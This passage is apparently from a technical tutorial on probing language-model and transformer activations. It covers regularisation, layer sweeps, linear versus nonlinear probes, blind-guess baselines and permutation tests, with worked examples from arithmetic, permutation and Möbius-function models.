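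Perfect training accuracy in this regime is no evidence that the probe will classify new examples correctly. Suppose a probe fits d examples perfectly, and we add one new activation. With d + 1 points, either label for the new one is compatible with a perfect fit to the old ones. Cover calls such a point ambiguous. However, his analysis assumes random labels and deliberately leaves out the possibility that the classes form separate clusters. With real features the classes often do, and a small penalty favours the hyperplane with the widest gap on either side, so a probe with more dimensions than examples can still classify new examples well.

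Vera's results include both outcomes. Each setting had 200 problems, about 120 of them for training, and each problem's vector had tens of thousands of coordinates because Vera joined the activations of several layers. On grade-school mathematics problems that Mistral-7B answered directly, the probe's AUROC was 1.00 on the training set and 0.57 on the test set. A probe retrained on randomly shuffled training labels scored 0.53. On multiple-choice questions from another benchmark, the same model's probe also had a training AUROC of 1.00, but its test AUROC was 0.86. The training AUROC was 1.00 in 11 of the 18 settings, and the test AUROC in those 11 ranged from 0.48 to 0.86.

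The 0.57 is not good evidence that the information is missing either. Its 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.79. Mistral got only 11% of these problems right, so a test set of 40 would contain about four correct answers, far too few to measure a ranking well.

### Choosing the penalty and testing once

To choose λ, the researcher fits a probe for each of several values and keeps the one that does best on the validation set. The training loss can't be used for this because it is always lowest with no penalty. Many programs take C instead of λ. In the notation above, C equals 1/(Nλ), so a large C means a weak penalty. Vera tried the seven powers of ten from 10⁻⁴ to 10², a sensible range when nobody knows in advance how widely the network spreads the feature over its coordinates. If the best value is at either end of the range, the range should be wider.

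The winning probe's validation score is slightly too high because the researcher chose the probe for that score, as with the best of several targets. The researcher therefore scores the probe on the test set, and does so only once. If they adjust the penalty after a disappointing test result, the test set becomes a second validation set.

### A sweep over layers and tokens

Repeating the procedure at every layer can show where a feature becomes linearly decodable. Some of Chen and colleagues' networks had to infer which of two rules had produced a sequence. In two-layer networks, linear probes for the rule were near chance after the first layer and highly accurate after the second. In one-layer networks, the probes stayed near chance, even though these networks also learned to continue the sequences correctly.

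*PermuFormer* (Kvinge, 2026) also swept over tokens. The PermuFormer model is a transformer with 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, trained on 306 tasks about permutations of 2 to 11 elements. In the permutation 31254, for example, three pairs of entries are out of order (3 before 1, 3 before 2 and 5 before 4), so its length is 3 and its parity is odd. The permutation rotates three elements and swaps the other two, so it must be applied six times to restore the original arrangement, which means its order is 6.

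Before giving an answer, the network writes an intermediate result that Kvinge calls a witness. For length, the witness is a shortest list of swaps of neighbours that produces the permutation; for parity, it is the length; and for order, it is the list of cycle sizes. Kvinge trained 60 probes per property, one for each layer at each of five points: the "=" that ends the prompt, the marker that opens the witness, the average over the witness tokens, the marker that closes the witness, and the marker before the answer. Kvinge used logistic regression with at most 1,000 solver iterations for parity, and ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, for length and order, which are numbers.

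| Property | Training examples | Test examples | When linear probes decode it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,654 | 414 | At "=", before the network writes anything |
| Parity | 1,743 | 436 | Only once the network writes the witness |
| Order | 1,738 | 435 | Gradually, with R² still around 0.8 at the end of the witness |

These probes have more than twice as many examples as coordinates, so they are less able to fit random labels than Vera's. By Cover's count, a hyperplane could perfectly separate the 1,743 parity examples under only about one in two million random labellings. Training scores would still overstate how well the probes work, since plain linear regression with 768 coordinates and 1,654 random targets reaches a training R² of about 0.46 on average. Kvinge rightly reports test scores, but describes the split only as 80/20. There are only two permutations of two elements and six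 of three, each in six notations, so a random split could easily put the same small permutation in both the training and test sets.

Length is decodable before parity, even though parity is just whether the length is odd or even. Kvinge points out that parity may be present in a nonlinear form, and that it is hard for transformers to learn because it is sensitive to small changes in the input. The scores also differ, in that a rough estimate of length can earn a high R² but is useless for predicting parity. The average length of a permutation of n elements is n(n − 1)/4, which rises from 0.5 for two elements to 27.5 for eleven. The prompt begins with the size, which alone explains about 85% of the variance in length if the probing data mix the sizes evenly, as the network's training data do. Even an R² of 0.99 would leave a typical error of about 1, enough to turn odd into even. So the early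 length result may come largely from the size token, and it doesn't imply that the network encodes the exact length at "=".

The late success with parity also has a simple explanation. By then the network has written the length as its witness, and there are only 56 possible lengths, from 0 to 55. In 768 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labeling of 56 points in general position, so it could learn "odd" or "even" separately for each length and then be tested on the same lengths. The probe's accuracy at that stage is good evidence that the network has written down the length, but weak evidence of a general direction for parity.

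### Choosing a layer

The best layer's test score in a sweep is always biased upwards. Suppose a feature is 1 in half the examples and no layer contains information about it. On 436 test examples, each probe's accuracy averages 50%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The best of 12 independent probes averages 54%, and the best of 60 about 56%. With 40 test examples, the best of 12 averages 63%. Activations in neighbouring layers are similar, so the real bias is smaller.

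Kvinge's comparison of notations has this weakness because it reports the highest test R² over the 12 layers for the number of cycles in a permutation. Probes decode this number at "=" when the prompt uses cycle notation, where one only has to count brackets, and much later for other notations. The comparison uses the maximum for every notation, so the difference between them is probably real, although the individual scores are somewhat too high.

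To avoid this, researchers can choose the layer on the validation data, as they do the penalty. Vera chooses layers using only the validation data and also reports results for a set of layers fixed in advance. Researchers can also report the test score at every layer, as Kvinge does for length, parity and order, as long as nobody then quotes the highest score as if its layer were the only one tried.

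## When is a nonlinear probe needed?

Kvinge's linear probes could not decode the parity of a permutation from the activations at the "=" token, but those activations might still have encoded parity nonlinearly. Testing this requires a nonlinear probe, which can have a curved decision boundary. A nonlinear probe can find features that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute a feature that the network never computed, so a positive result needs more checking.

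### The MLP probe

For a yes/no feature, an MLP probe with one hidden layer outputs

p = σ(v·relu(Wx + b) + c)

where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. W has h rows, and each row, together with its entry in b, forms one hidden unit. The unit outputs zero on one side of a hyperplane and rises steadily on the other. By adding up enough of these units, the probe can bend its boundary into almost any shape. It can also imitate a linear probe exactly, because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, so two hidden units are enough to reproduce any linear score.

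With d coordinates and k classes, an MLP with one hidden layer of h units has h(d + 1) + k(h + 1) parameters, while a linear probe has k(d + 1). In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) probed small addition networks for the ten possible values of a digit, using 64 hidden units on 256 coordinates. Their MLP had 17,098 parameters and their linear probe had 2,570, both trained on 4,000 sums. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) used 512 hidden units on activations with 2,304 coordinates, which makes about 1.2 million parameters for 560 training sums.

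Both groups trained their MLPs with Adam, a standard gradient method, for 1,000 and 10,000 passes through the data respectively. Training for a long time on few examples can cause overfitting, so researchers often add an L2 penalty or use early stopping, which ends training once the score on held-out data stops improving. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), a study of models that link images and text, uses both, with a penalty strength of 10⁻⁴ and a stop after ten passes without improvement on a held-out fifth of the training data.

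The loss of an MLP, unlike that of logistic regression, isn't convex. Runs with different starting weights can reach different solutions, so it is worth training several and reporting the spread. The starting weights also have to be random. If they were all zero, every gradient except the one for the output bias c would be zero too, and the probe would learn only the class frequencies.

### Exclusive or

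The smallest problem a linear probe cannot solve is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. XOR is common in mathematics. For example, the sum of two integers is odd when exactly one of them is odd, and the composition of two permutations is odd when exactly one of them is odd.

Suppose the activation contains a and b along separate directions. As with black and white discs in Othello, no line separates the two classes, because any linear score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c satisfies

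s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)

A linear probe on two bits a and b cannot perfectly classify their XOR. The probe's score is w₁a + w₂b + c, so its scores at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, as do its scores at (0,1) and (1,0). A perfect probe would need the first two scores to be negative and the other two to be positive, which is impossible because the sums are equal. If the four inputs are equally common, the best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, which the line a + b = ½ reaches by misclassifying only (1,1).

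A logistic-regression probe won't even find that line. If the four combinations are equally common, the gradient is zero when the weights are zero. Since the loss is convex, that point is the minimum, and the probe outputs ½ for every input. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded two random bits in 64 dimensions and trained a linear probe to predict whether they were equal, and it got 50.1% right.

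Two hidden units solve the problem. Lecture slides by Cinar and Gaussier (2020), *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce the solution from a well-known textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville:

relu(a + b) − 2 relu(a + b − 1)

| a | b | relu(a + b) | relu(a + b − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer maps the two inputs that should give 1 to the same point, (1, 0), and the others to (0, 0) and (2, 1), so a straight line can now separate the two groups.

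### A feature in the size of a projection

A network can also store a feature in the size of an activation's component along a direction, regardless of its sign. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* was a competition built around such a network, which reads a short text and predicts eight yes/no features, such as whether the text mentions a food or a country. At one layer, seven of the features each have their own direction, and entrants had to find the eighth and explain how the network stores it.

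In an analysis from July 2026, one entrant trained a linear probe and an MLP for each feature on the layer's 64 coordinates. For seven features, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the MLP 0.987. The network got "country" right more than 95% of the time, and its later layers received only these activations as input, so the activations must have contained the information even though the linear probe did not detect it.

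The entrant then tested possible forms, starting with the easiest to test. The best of 63 simple combinations of two other features matched "country" only 51.2% of the time, which ruled out that form. Assigning each activation to the class with the nearer average got 49.5% right. The length of the activation did better, with an AUROC of 0.79, because texts that mention a country tended to have shorter activations. Length therefore mattered, though apparently more in some directions than in others.

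A quadratic probe can find out which directions matter. Its score is

s(x) = xᵀAx + w·x + b

where the symmetric matrix A gives a weight to every square and product of coordinates. This is still logistic regression, with the squares and products as extra inputs, so the loss stays convex. To keep the number of inputs down, the entrant first reduced the activations to their eight main directions of variation, which gives only 36 squares and products instead of 2,080. The AUROC was 0.973.

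The matrix A also reveals the form of the feature. Along its eigenvectors qᵢ, which are perpendicular axes, the quadratic part becomes a plain sum of squares:

xᵀAx = Σ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)².

One eigenvalue, −8.47, was more than three times as large in magnitude as any other. Because it is negative, the score for "country" falls as the activation moves away from zero in either direction along the corresponding eigenvector. This eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe direction for "food". The entrant squared the projection onto the food direction, and this value alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

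So one direction encoded two features, with "food" in the sign of the projection and "country" in its absolute value. Suppose texts with a country have projections of −½ or ½, texts without one have −2 or 2, and the positive values belong to texts with a food. A threshold at zero identifies food perfectly, but no threshold identifies country. The AUROC for country is exactly 0.5, because a text with a country has a larger projection than a text without one half the time. Squaring the projection lets a threshold identify country, and so does an MLP, which can compute the absolute value of z as relu(z) + relu(−z).

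A second entrant confirmed that the network uses this arrangement. They used a plane instead of a single axis and moved activations towards or away from its centre. Moving the activations of texts without a country inwards made the network predict "country" in 82.1% of cases, and moving those of texts with a country outwards removed that prediction in 99.2%. The other seven predictions hardly changed. The entrant also found that a linear probe could decode "country" well just before the layer's ReLU. Most of the signal was in coordinates that were almost always negative, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. A feature can therefore stop being linearly decodable within a single layer.

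BlueDot's network was made for a puzzle, so it says little about how often ordinary training produces such codes. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe networks that store each item of a sequence at a different scale. In one dimension, with items equal to +1 or −1, such a code might be

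h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃.

The sign of h gives x₁, because the other terms are too small to change it. But a threshold on h gets x₂ right at most 75% of the time, because the two values of x₂ alternate in blocks along the line. To decode x₂, one has to subtract x₁ and take the sign of what is left. The researchers compare the code to an onion, and their probe works the same way, repeatedly identifying the largest item and removing it.

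### Polynomial probes

A quadratic probe is one of many possible nonlinear probes. Lee and Kondor argue that polynomials are the natural steps beyond linear probes. They begin with two networks that always give the same output scores. Each network computes its scores by multiplying its final activation by a matrix, so

Λ′h′ = Λh

for every input, where h and h′ are the two activations. If the matrices lose no information and the activations span all their dimensions, this equation has the solution h′ = Mh for a fixed invertible matrix M. Allowing for biases in the outputs adds a constant shift. The two networks may therefore use different coordinates for the same computation, and a type of probe that finds a feature in one should be able to find it in the other.

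Linear probes meet this requirement, since a weighted sum of the coordinates of h is also a weighted sum of the coordinates of h′, plus a constant. A probe restricted to ten coordinates does not, because M can spread those ten over all the others. To keep the probe simple, Lee and Kondor also require every score it can produce to be a weighted sum of the same finite list of functions. They prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements. Degree 1 gives the linear probe and degree 2 gives the quadratic probe, which computes XOR exactly as a + b − 2ab. In their test with two bits, the linear probe performed at chance, while the quadratic probe classified every example correctly.

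Some arithmetic features need a higher degree. Suppose the activation contains a number's last digit only as an angle θ, with the ten digits evenly spaced around a circle. Then cos 5θ is +1 at every even digit and −1 at every odd one. With x = cos θ, this is 16x⁵ − 20x³ + 5x, a polynomial of degree 5, and no polynomial of lower degree can separate the two classes. A quadratic probe for parity would therefore fail, although the activation determines the digit completely. Lee and Kondor found the same pattern in their experiments with what they call circular N-parity. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 performed at chance and those of degree N scored at least 0.985.

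The argument is weaker at earlier layers, where most probing happens, because the symmetry is exact only at the final layer, as Lee and Kondor acknowledge. It also counts against MLPs only in part. An MLP with 64 hidden units can handle any such change of coordinates too, because W and b can absorb it. It fails only the second requirement, since the sum of two such MLPs generally needs 128 units. The better reason to try a quadratic probe first is that its weights show the form of the feature, as in the puzzle.

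Quadratic probes are also large. A full one on d coordinates has (d + 2)(d + 1)/2 adjustable numbers, which is 2,145 for 64 coordinates and about 8.4 million for 4,096. A cheaper version uses just one product of two linear scores, plus a linear part:

s(x) = (u·x + s₀)(v·x + t₀) + w·x + b.

Lee and Kondor tested this on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which depends on the product of two features, as XOR does. Their inputs were 60 scores from simpler linear probes on three sizes of the language model Pythia. The AUROC was 0.73 to 0.76 for a linear probe, 0.82 to 0.87 for a full quadratic probe and 0.90 to 0.96 for the single product. The full quadratic probe includes the single product as a special case, but it overfitted, reaching an AUROC of at least 0.995 on its training data.

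### When the probe does the computing

If an activation contains only the parities of two numbers, an MLP can predict the parity of their sum perfectly, even though the network has never combined them. A linear probe can also do some arithmetic, as with the carry, but an MLP can do far more. This complicates the common interpretation, stated in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), that a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes indicates a nonlinear representation.

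A nonlinear probe can succeed by computing a property that the network itself has not computed. Kim and Kim (2026) give an example in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*. One of their forecasting networks splits a series into patches of 16 values and turns each patch into an activation with a linear map. They probed for properties such as the patch's variance, sorted into four equally common classes. Directly after the linear map, linear probes got between 28% and 55% right, depending on the property and the dataset, where chance is 25%. A matching MLP probe was already at its ceiling. Computing variance requires squaring, which the network had not yet done, so the MLP probe must have computed the variance itself.

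Baeumel and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on three-digit sums with the digits reversed, so that the units come first and no answer digit depends on a later one. The networks differed in whether the input and the output had one token per digit or one per number. At "=", a network that writes digit by digit needs only the units digit of the answer, while one that writes the whole number needs all three digits. As expected, linear probes on the last layer decoded all three digits when the output was a single token, but only the units digit when it was split into digits.

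The MLP probes mostly gave the same results as the linear probes. The exception was the network that read whole numbers and wrote single digits, where the MLP probes predicted the tens and hundreds better than chance at layers 1 and 2. Baeumel and colleagues attributed this to probe capacity, because the effect was gone by layer 3 and the linear probes never showed it. That is plausible, but the network could also have computed part of the later digits and then overwritten them. Probing the same layers for the digits of the two input numbers would help distinguish these explanations. If the input digits also become harder to decode at layer 3, the MLP probes were probably doing the addition.

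Elsewhere they interpret an MLP's advantage differently. In the network that both read and wrote whole numbers, the MLP decoded the units digit much better than the linear probe, and they suggest that the digit may be encoded nonlinearly. The different interpretation is reasonable because this network got the units digit right 86% of the time and had to compute it at "=", which is independent evidence that its activations contained the digit.

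Linear probes also found later digits when the task required them. With digits in the usual order, where the first answer digit depends on carries, linear accuracy in the network with the exception rose from 12% to 69% on the second digit and from 18% to 56% on the third.

Sun and colleagues probed Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, for the first digit of its answers to three-digit sums. The probe they call linear did badly at every layer, while an MLP, a circular probe and multi-class logistic regression all reached about 92% in the last few layers. Logistic regression is also linear in the activations, so reading the digit didn't require a nonlinear probe. The first probe failed because it treats the digit as a quantity. It outputs one number and rounds it to the nearest digit, so it needs all the digits in order along a single direction. Logistic regression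 gives each digit its own direction and picks the digit with the highest score, which can work even if the digits lie around a circle.

The same probes predicted the correct first digit more than 90% of the time in the late layers, even though the data included many sums that the model got wrong. To check whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues trained MLPs on layer 5 to decode the digits of the two input numbers, which they did with 88% to 100% accuracy. Yet probes at that layer could not predict the sum's first digit well. Having the inputs available was evidently not enough, so the success in later layers is probably due partly to the model's own computation. Later activations might still contain the inputs in a form that is easier to add, and the researchers conclude cautiously that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result.

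### Comparing the two scores

| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The feature is linearly decodable |
| Low | High | The form is nonlinear, another label would be linear, or the probe computes the feature |
| Low | Low | The feature is absent, its form is too complex for both probes, or they had too little data |
| High | Low | The feature is linearly decodable, and the nonlinear probe trained badly |

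When a linear probe and an MLP both succeed, the linear probe is enough. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used both to predict the logarithms of numbers in addition problems. An MLP with 256 hidden units had no clear advantage over the linear probe. This supports the title's claim for the size of numbers, but both probes usually failed to recover the exact value.

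If only the MLP succeeds, the next step is to look for a better label, as with "mine" and "theirs" in Othello, and to check whether the quantities used to compute the feature can be decoded at the same layer. The evidence from the puzzle network is stronger, because changing the size of the projection changed the network's answers.

Failure of both a linear probe and an MLP is more informative than failure of one, as Baeumel and colleagues point out, but an MLP with 64 hidden units and a few thousand examples can't learn every function. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines ten combinations of model and task in which adding a vector to the activations made the model do the task, although the answer could not be decoded from the activations with the model's own output map. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units recovered the answer in five combinations and failed in the other five. The vector's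 success where the MLP failed doesn't show that the original activations encoded the answer, because the vector may have supplied what was missing.

An MLP can score below a linear probe even though two hidden units are enough for it to reproduce one. Training may find a solution that fits the training data better but new data worse, or it may stop before reaching a good one. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, the MLP did worse than logistic regression on word counts, which are mostly zeros. Overfitting is a likely cause, because the probe was flexible and many of the words were rare. Early stopping also left the MLP with a fifth fewer training examples.

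*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a similar case with probes that predict how often a language model will solve a problem. At the model's high reasoning setting, the MLPs lost more accuracy than the linear probes. The paper suggests that the signal may have become less accessible, not just nonlinear. The linear probe's decline could support that, but the MLP's extra decline can't, because the linear probe was still using information that the MLP had failed to use. One remedy is to add a linear score directly to the MLP's output and penalize the hidden units more strongly, so that the probe departs from a straight boundary only when this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

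## What accuracy is possible without looking at the activations?

A probe's accuracy means little on its own. The natural comparison is with someone who has to guess the labels without seeing the activations.

Suppose the target has k classes, and class i makes up a share pᵢ of the test examples. Someone who knows only these shares has three obvious ways to guess. Picking a class uniformly at random gives an expected accuracy of 1/k, whatever the shares are. Picking class i with probability pᵢ gives an expected accuracy of Σ pᵢ², because the guess and the label are both class i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ. Always picking the most common class gives an accuracy of max pᵢ, the majority rate.

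| Strategy | Accuracy | Two classes split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/k | 50% |
| Proportional | Σ pᵢ² | 82% |
| Constant | max pᵢ | 90% |

Researchers have used "chance" to mean the accuracy of uniform, proportional or constant guessing. With a 90/10 split, a probe that scores 86% is 36 percentage points above the uniform guess, 4 above the proportional one and 4 below the constant one. Gerrity, Treuting and colleagues (2025) warn in *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space* that the choice changes how large an improvement seems. They instead use balanced accuracy, which gives the proportional and constant guesses the same score.

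### The best blind guess

The constant guess is the best of all rules that ignore the activations. Any such rule picks class i with some probability qᵢ that doesn't depend on the example, so its accuracy is

Σ qᵢpᵢ.

This is a weighted average of the class shares, and an average can't exceed its largest term, max pᵢ.

A guesser could also label the whole test set at once, for example by guessing 1 for exactly 10% of the examples. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* that even then, if the examples are in random order, no blind rule beats labelling a fixed number of randomly chosen examples 1 and the rest 0. The best number depends on the score, and for accuracy it is none or all of them, which is the constant guess again. They leave the case of more than two classes open, but the averaging argument covers it for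 accuracy, with qᵢ as the share of examples that the rule assigns to class i.

The guesser needs to know which class is most common, and can usually find this out from the training labels. But when two classes are almost equally common, the most common class in the training set can differ from the one in the test set. Always guessing the training set's most common class then scores slightly below the test set's majority rate.

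### What the activations can add

Now let the guesser see the activation h. The ideal rule picks the most probable class given h and is right with probability maxᵢ P(i | h). Its overall accuracy is the average of this over all activations:

A* = E[maxᵢ P(i | h)].

For any class j, maxᵢ P(i | h) is at least P(j | h). Averaging both sides over h gives A* ≥ pⱼ. Taking j to be the most common class shows that A* is at least the majority rate.

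Security researchers use the same two quantities to measure how much a system leaks about a secret. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) defines one such measure as A* minus the majority rate, where h is what an attacker observes. *Information Leakage Games* (2017) gives the general condition under which such a leak is never negative, which is that the measure of guessing success is convex. The largest of several probabilities is a convex function of them, so it meets this condition.

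The ideal rule may be too complicated for a linear probe, but the best linear probe can't do worse than the constant guess either, since setting its weights to zero gives a constant guess. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, call this option "optional ignorance" and prove the corresponding result for the cross-entropy loss. A trained probe can still score lower than the constant guess on test data.

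A* can equal the majority rate even when the activations contain information about the feature. Suppose 10% of examples have label 1, and the probability of a 1 is 2% for half of the activations and 18% for the other half. The activations carry information about the label, but 0 is always the better guess, so even the ideal rule scores only 90%. Pries and colleagues call it "a major warning sign" when a model loses to a blind baseline, and *The Dutch Draw* (2022), which introduced their baseline, questions how much such a model has learned. That is fair for a model built to maximise accuracy, but a probe is meant to detect information, so not beating the majority rate is weaker evidence that it has failed.

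### Lopsided mathematical targets

The majority-class baseline can be very high in mathematics. In *Machine Learning meets Algebraic Combinatorics*, Chau, Jenne and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the coefficients of the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial of a pair of permutations. For permutations of five elements, the coefficient of q is 0 for 2,793 of the 2,880 test pairs, 1 for 77 and 2 for 10, so always answering 0 scores 97.0%. An MLP scored 99.5%, which is only 2.5 points higher but removes about five sixths of the errors.

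The coefficient of q² is even more lopsided, with 2,876 zeros and four ones. The MLP's accuracy was 99.9%, and its macro F1, which weights each class equally, was 50.0%. Always answering 0 would get the same scores. A transformer found all four ones. Chau and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict mHeight, a number computed from certain patterns in a permutation. The regression's accuracy on permutations of 8, 9 and 10 elements was 91.4%, 93.2% and 94.2%, exactly the majority rate each time.

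An accuracy near 50% can also be close to the majority-class baseline when there are more than two classes. In *Int2Int*, Charton (2025) trained a transformer to predict the rank of an elliptic curve, a whole number that measures how plentiful the curve's rational points are. After 100 rounds of training, it was right for 49.9% of 10,000 test curves. But 49.6% of the curves had rank 1, so always guessing rank 1 would have been almost as accurate. The result would have been impressive if five ranks had been equally common, because guessing would then have been right only 20% of the time.

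These are baselines for the networks' outputs, not for probes. The same rule applies to both because the proof holds for any h, whether h is the input to a network or the activation given to a probe.

### The Möbius function

A probe can beat the majority rate even when the activations encode only part of the feature. One example is the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise n is called squarefree, and μ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd. So μ(12) = 0 because 4 divides 12, while μ(15) = 1 and μ(30) = −1.

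A random large integer escapes divisibility by p² with probability 1 − 1/p². Multiplying over all primes gives the share of squarefree numbers:

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/25)… = 6/π² ≈ 60.8%.

These split evenly between 1 and −1, so the values 0, 1 and −1 have shares of 39.2%, 30.4% and 30.4%. The formula for A* also works when h is a single fact about n:

| What the guesser knows about n | Best guess | Accuracy |
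|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 39.2% |
| Whether n is even | 0 if even, 1 if odd | 50.0% |
| Whether n is squarefree | 1 if squarefree, 0 if not | 69.6% |
| μ(n) itself | μ(n) | 100% |

Evenness helps because half of all even numbers are divisible by 4 and so not squarefree. Only 40.5% of even numbers are squarefree, compared with 81.1% of odd ones. Guessing 0 for even numbers is right 59.5% of the time, and guessing 1 for odd numbers is right 40.5% of the time, which averages to 50%. So a probe that detected only the last binary digit of n would beat the majority rate by almost 11 points. A probe that detected squarefreeness but not the sign would beat the majority rate by 30 points.

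In *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained small transformers to predict μ(n) for n up to 10¹³. The input was a list of the remainders of n modulo the first 100 primes, which makes it hard to see whether a square divides n. Accuracy reached 50.98%. The network correctly classified 85% of the zeros, 38% of the ones and 20% of the minus ones, but it did not consistently distinguish 1 from −1. When Lowry-Duda trained and tested on squarefree numbers only, where a constant guess also gets about 50%, accuracy was about 50%.

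The networks seem to have relied on divisibility by small primes. A network that received only the remainders modulo 2 and 3 predicted whether n was squarefree with 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as the 70.6% with all 100 primes. Always guessing "squarefree" scores 60.8%.

Pozdnyakov (2026) proves in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* that some kinds of training can't do much better. One theorem covers fully connected networks that learn by a noisy form of gradient descent and receive either the remainders of n modulo many primes or the digits of n in a prime base. As the number of inputs grows, the probability that such a network beats the constant prediction 0 by even a modest margin shrinks to zero, provided that training time and precision grow only polynomially. The theorem doesn't cover transformers like Lowry-Duda's, though Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too.

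The theorem is about squared error, so it is compatible with 50.98% accuracy. If we know only that n is squarefree, 1 and −1 are equally likely, so predicting 0 still gives the lowest expected squared error. Knowing whether n is squarefree therefore raises accuracy by 30 points but doesn't reduce squared error. To find out whether activations encode the sign, a researcher can score the probe on squarefree numbers alone, where always guessing the same sign gets 50%.

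Simple properties of the input can also raise the baseline for other targets. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B's activations just before it answered a question, to predict whether the answer would be correct. Kazei also trained four baseline classifiers on properties of the question, such as its words, length and subject. The probe beat the best of these by at most 3 points, which was within the variation between test folds. Even that margin slightly overstates the probe's advantage, because Kazei took the best of 29 layers but the best of only four baselines. A probe that distinguished refusals from wrong answers did better, with a margin of 7.4 points.

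### Shuffling the labels

The formulas describe ideal guessers. A real probing procedure, with thousands of weights and a choice of penalties and layers, may score quite differently when there is nothing to find. The permuted-label baseline measures this directly. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, give a standard account of the method, which works as follows:

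1. Train and test the probe on the true labels and record its accuracy.
2. Shuffle the labels within the training, validation and test sets, leaving the activations in place. The class shares stay the same, but any connection between labels and activations is gone.
3. Repeat the entire procedure on the shuffled data, including the choice of penalty and layer.
4. Do this w times, with a new shuffle each time.
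5. Count the shuffles, b, that score at least as high as the true labels. The p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1).

*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends retraining the probe on shuffled labels, although keeping the trained probe and shuffling only the test labels is quicker. Retraining tests whether the procedure can find any signal, not just whether one particular probe has found it. It also makes the comparison fair when the researcher picks the best of many layers, because the shuffled scores get the same upward bias.

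The "+1" counts the true labelling as one of the possible labellings. Without it, the p-value would be zero whenever no shuffle beats the true labels. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) found this error in many software packages. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when all the shuffles give different labellings. The smallest possible p-value is 0.05 with 19 shuffles and 0.001 with 999.

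A probe trained on shuffled labels can score below the majority-class rate. Its predictions are unrelated to the test labels, so its expected accuracy is Σ qᵢpᵢ, where qᵢ is the fraction of the time it predicts class i and pᵢ is the fraction of test examples in that class. With a 90/10 split, a heavily regularised probe will always predict the common class and score 90%. A probe that memorises its shuffled training labels may predict the rare class 10% of the time and score about 82%.

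A probe can beat the permuted-label baseline while scoring below the majority rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test examples are positive, and a probe labels 100 examples as positive. With shuffled labels, about 10 of those would be right, for an accuracy of about 82%. If 30 are right with the true labels, accuracy is 86%. This is below the majority rate of 90%, but it is far above the shuffled accuracy, which is good evidence that the activations contain information about the label.

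Near-duplicates can inflate a probe's accuracy if they are in both the training and test sets. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) tests for this problem in medical data with several recordings of each patient. It shuffles diagnoses between patients, so that all of one patient's recordings still share a label. If a patient's recordings are in both sets, a classifier can recognise the patient and score above chance even on shuffled diagnoses. The same test works for sums if pairs like 555+448 and 448+555 always get the same shuffled label. If the probe still beats every blind guess, such pairs have probably ended up in both sets.

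*Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) explains that a small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that activations and labels are independent. That doesn't show that the network learned the feature. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes for 164 concepts scored 0.50 with shuffled labels, but their median accuracy was already 0.653 on an untrained network and 0.998 after some training.

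### Sampling error and the paired test

A probe's test accuracy is an average of ones and zeros, one for each right or wrong prediction. If its true accuracy is a, each of these has variance a(1 − a), so with n independent test examples the standard error is

√(a(1 − a)/n).

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n test examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 90%, this is 3 percentage points with 100 examples, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.3 with 10,000. The formula treats the probe as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that comes from training on a different sample. It also underestimates the standard error if the test set contains near-duplicates.

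The majority rate varies between samples too. In Chau and colleagues' data, the coefficient of q is 0 for 97.3% of all 14,400 pairs of permutations of five elements, compared with 97.0% of the pairs in the test set. Comparing the probe with the constant guess on the same test examples removes this source of error.

A paired test does that by looking only at the examples where exactly one of the two is right. Let g be the number that the probe gets right and the constant guess gets wrong, and l the number for which the reverse is true. The difference in accuracy is (g − l)/n. If neither is better, each of these g + l examples is equally likely to go either way, so

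z = (g − l)/√(g + l)

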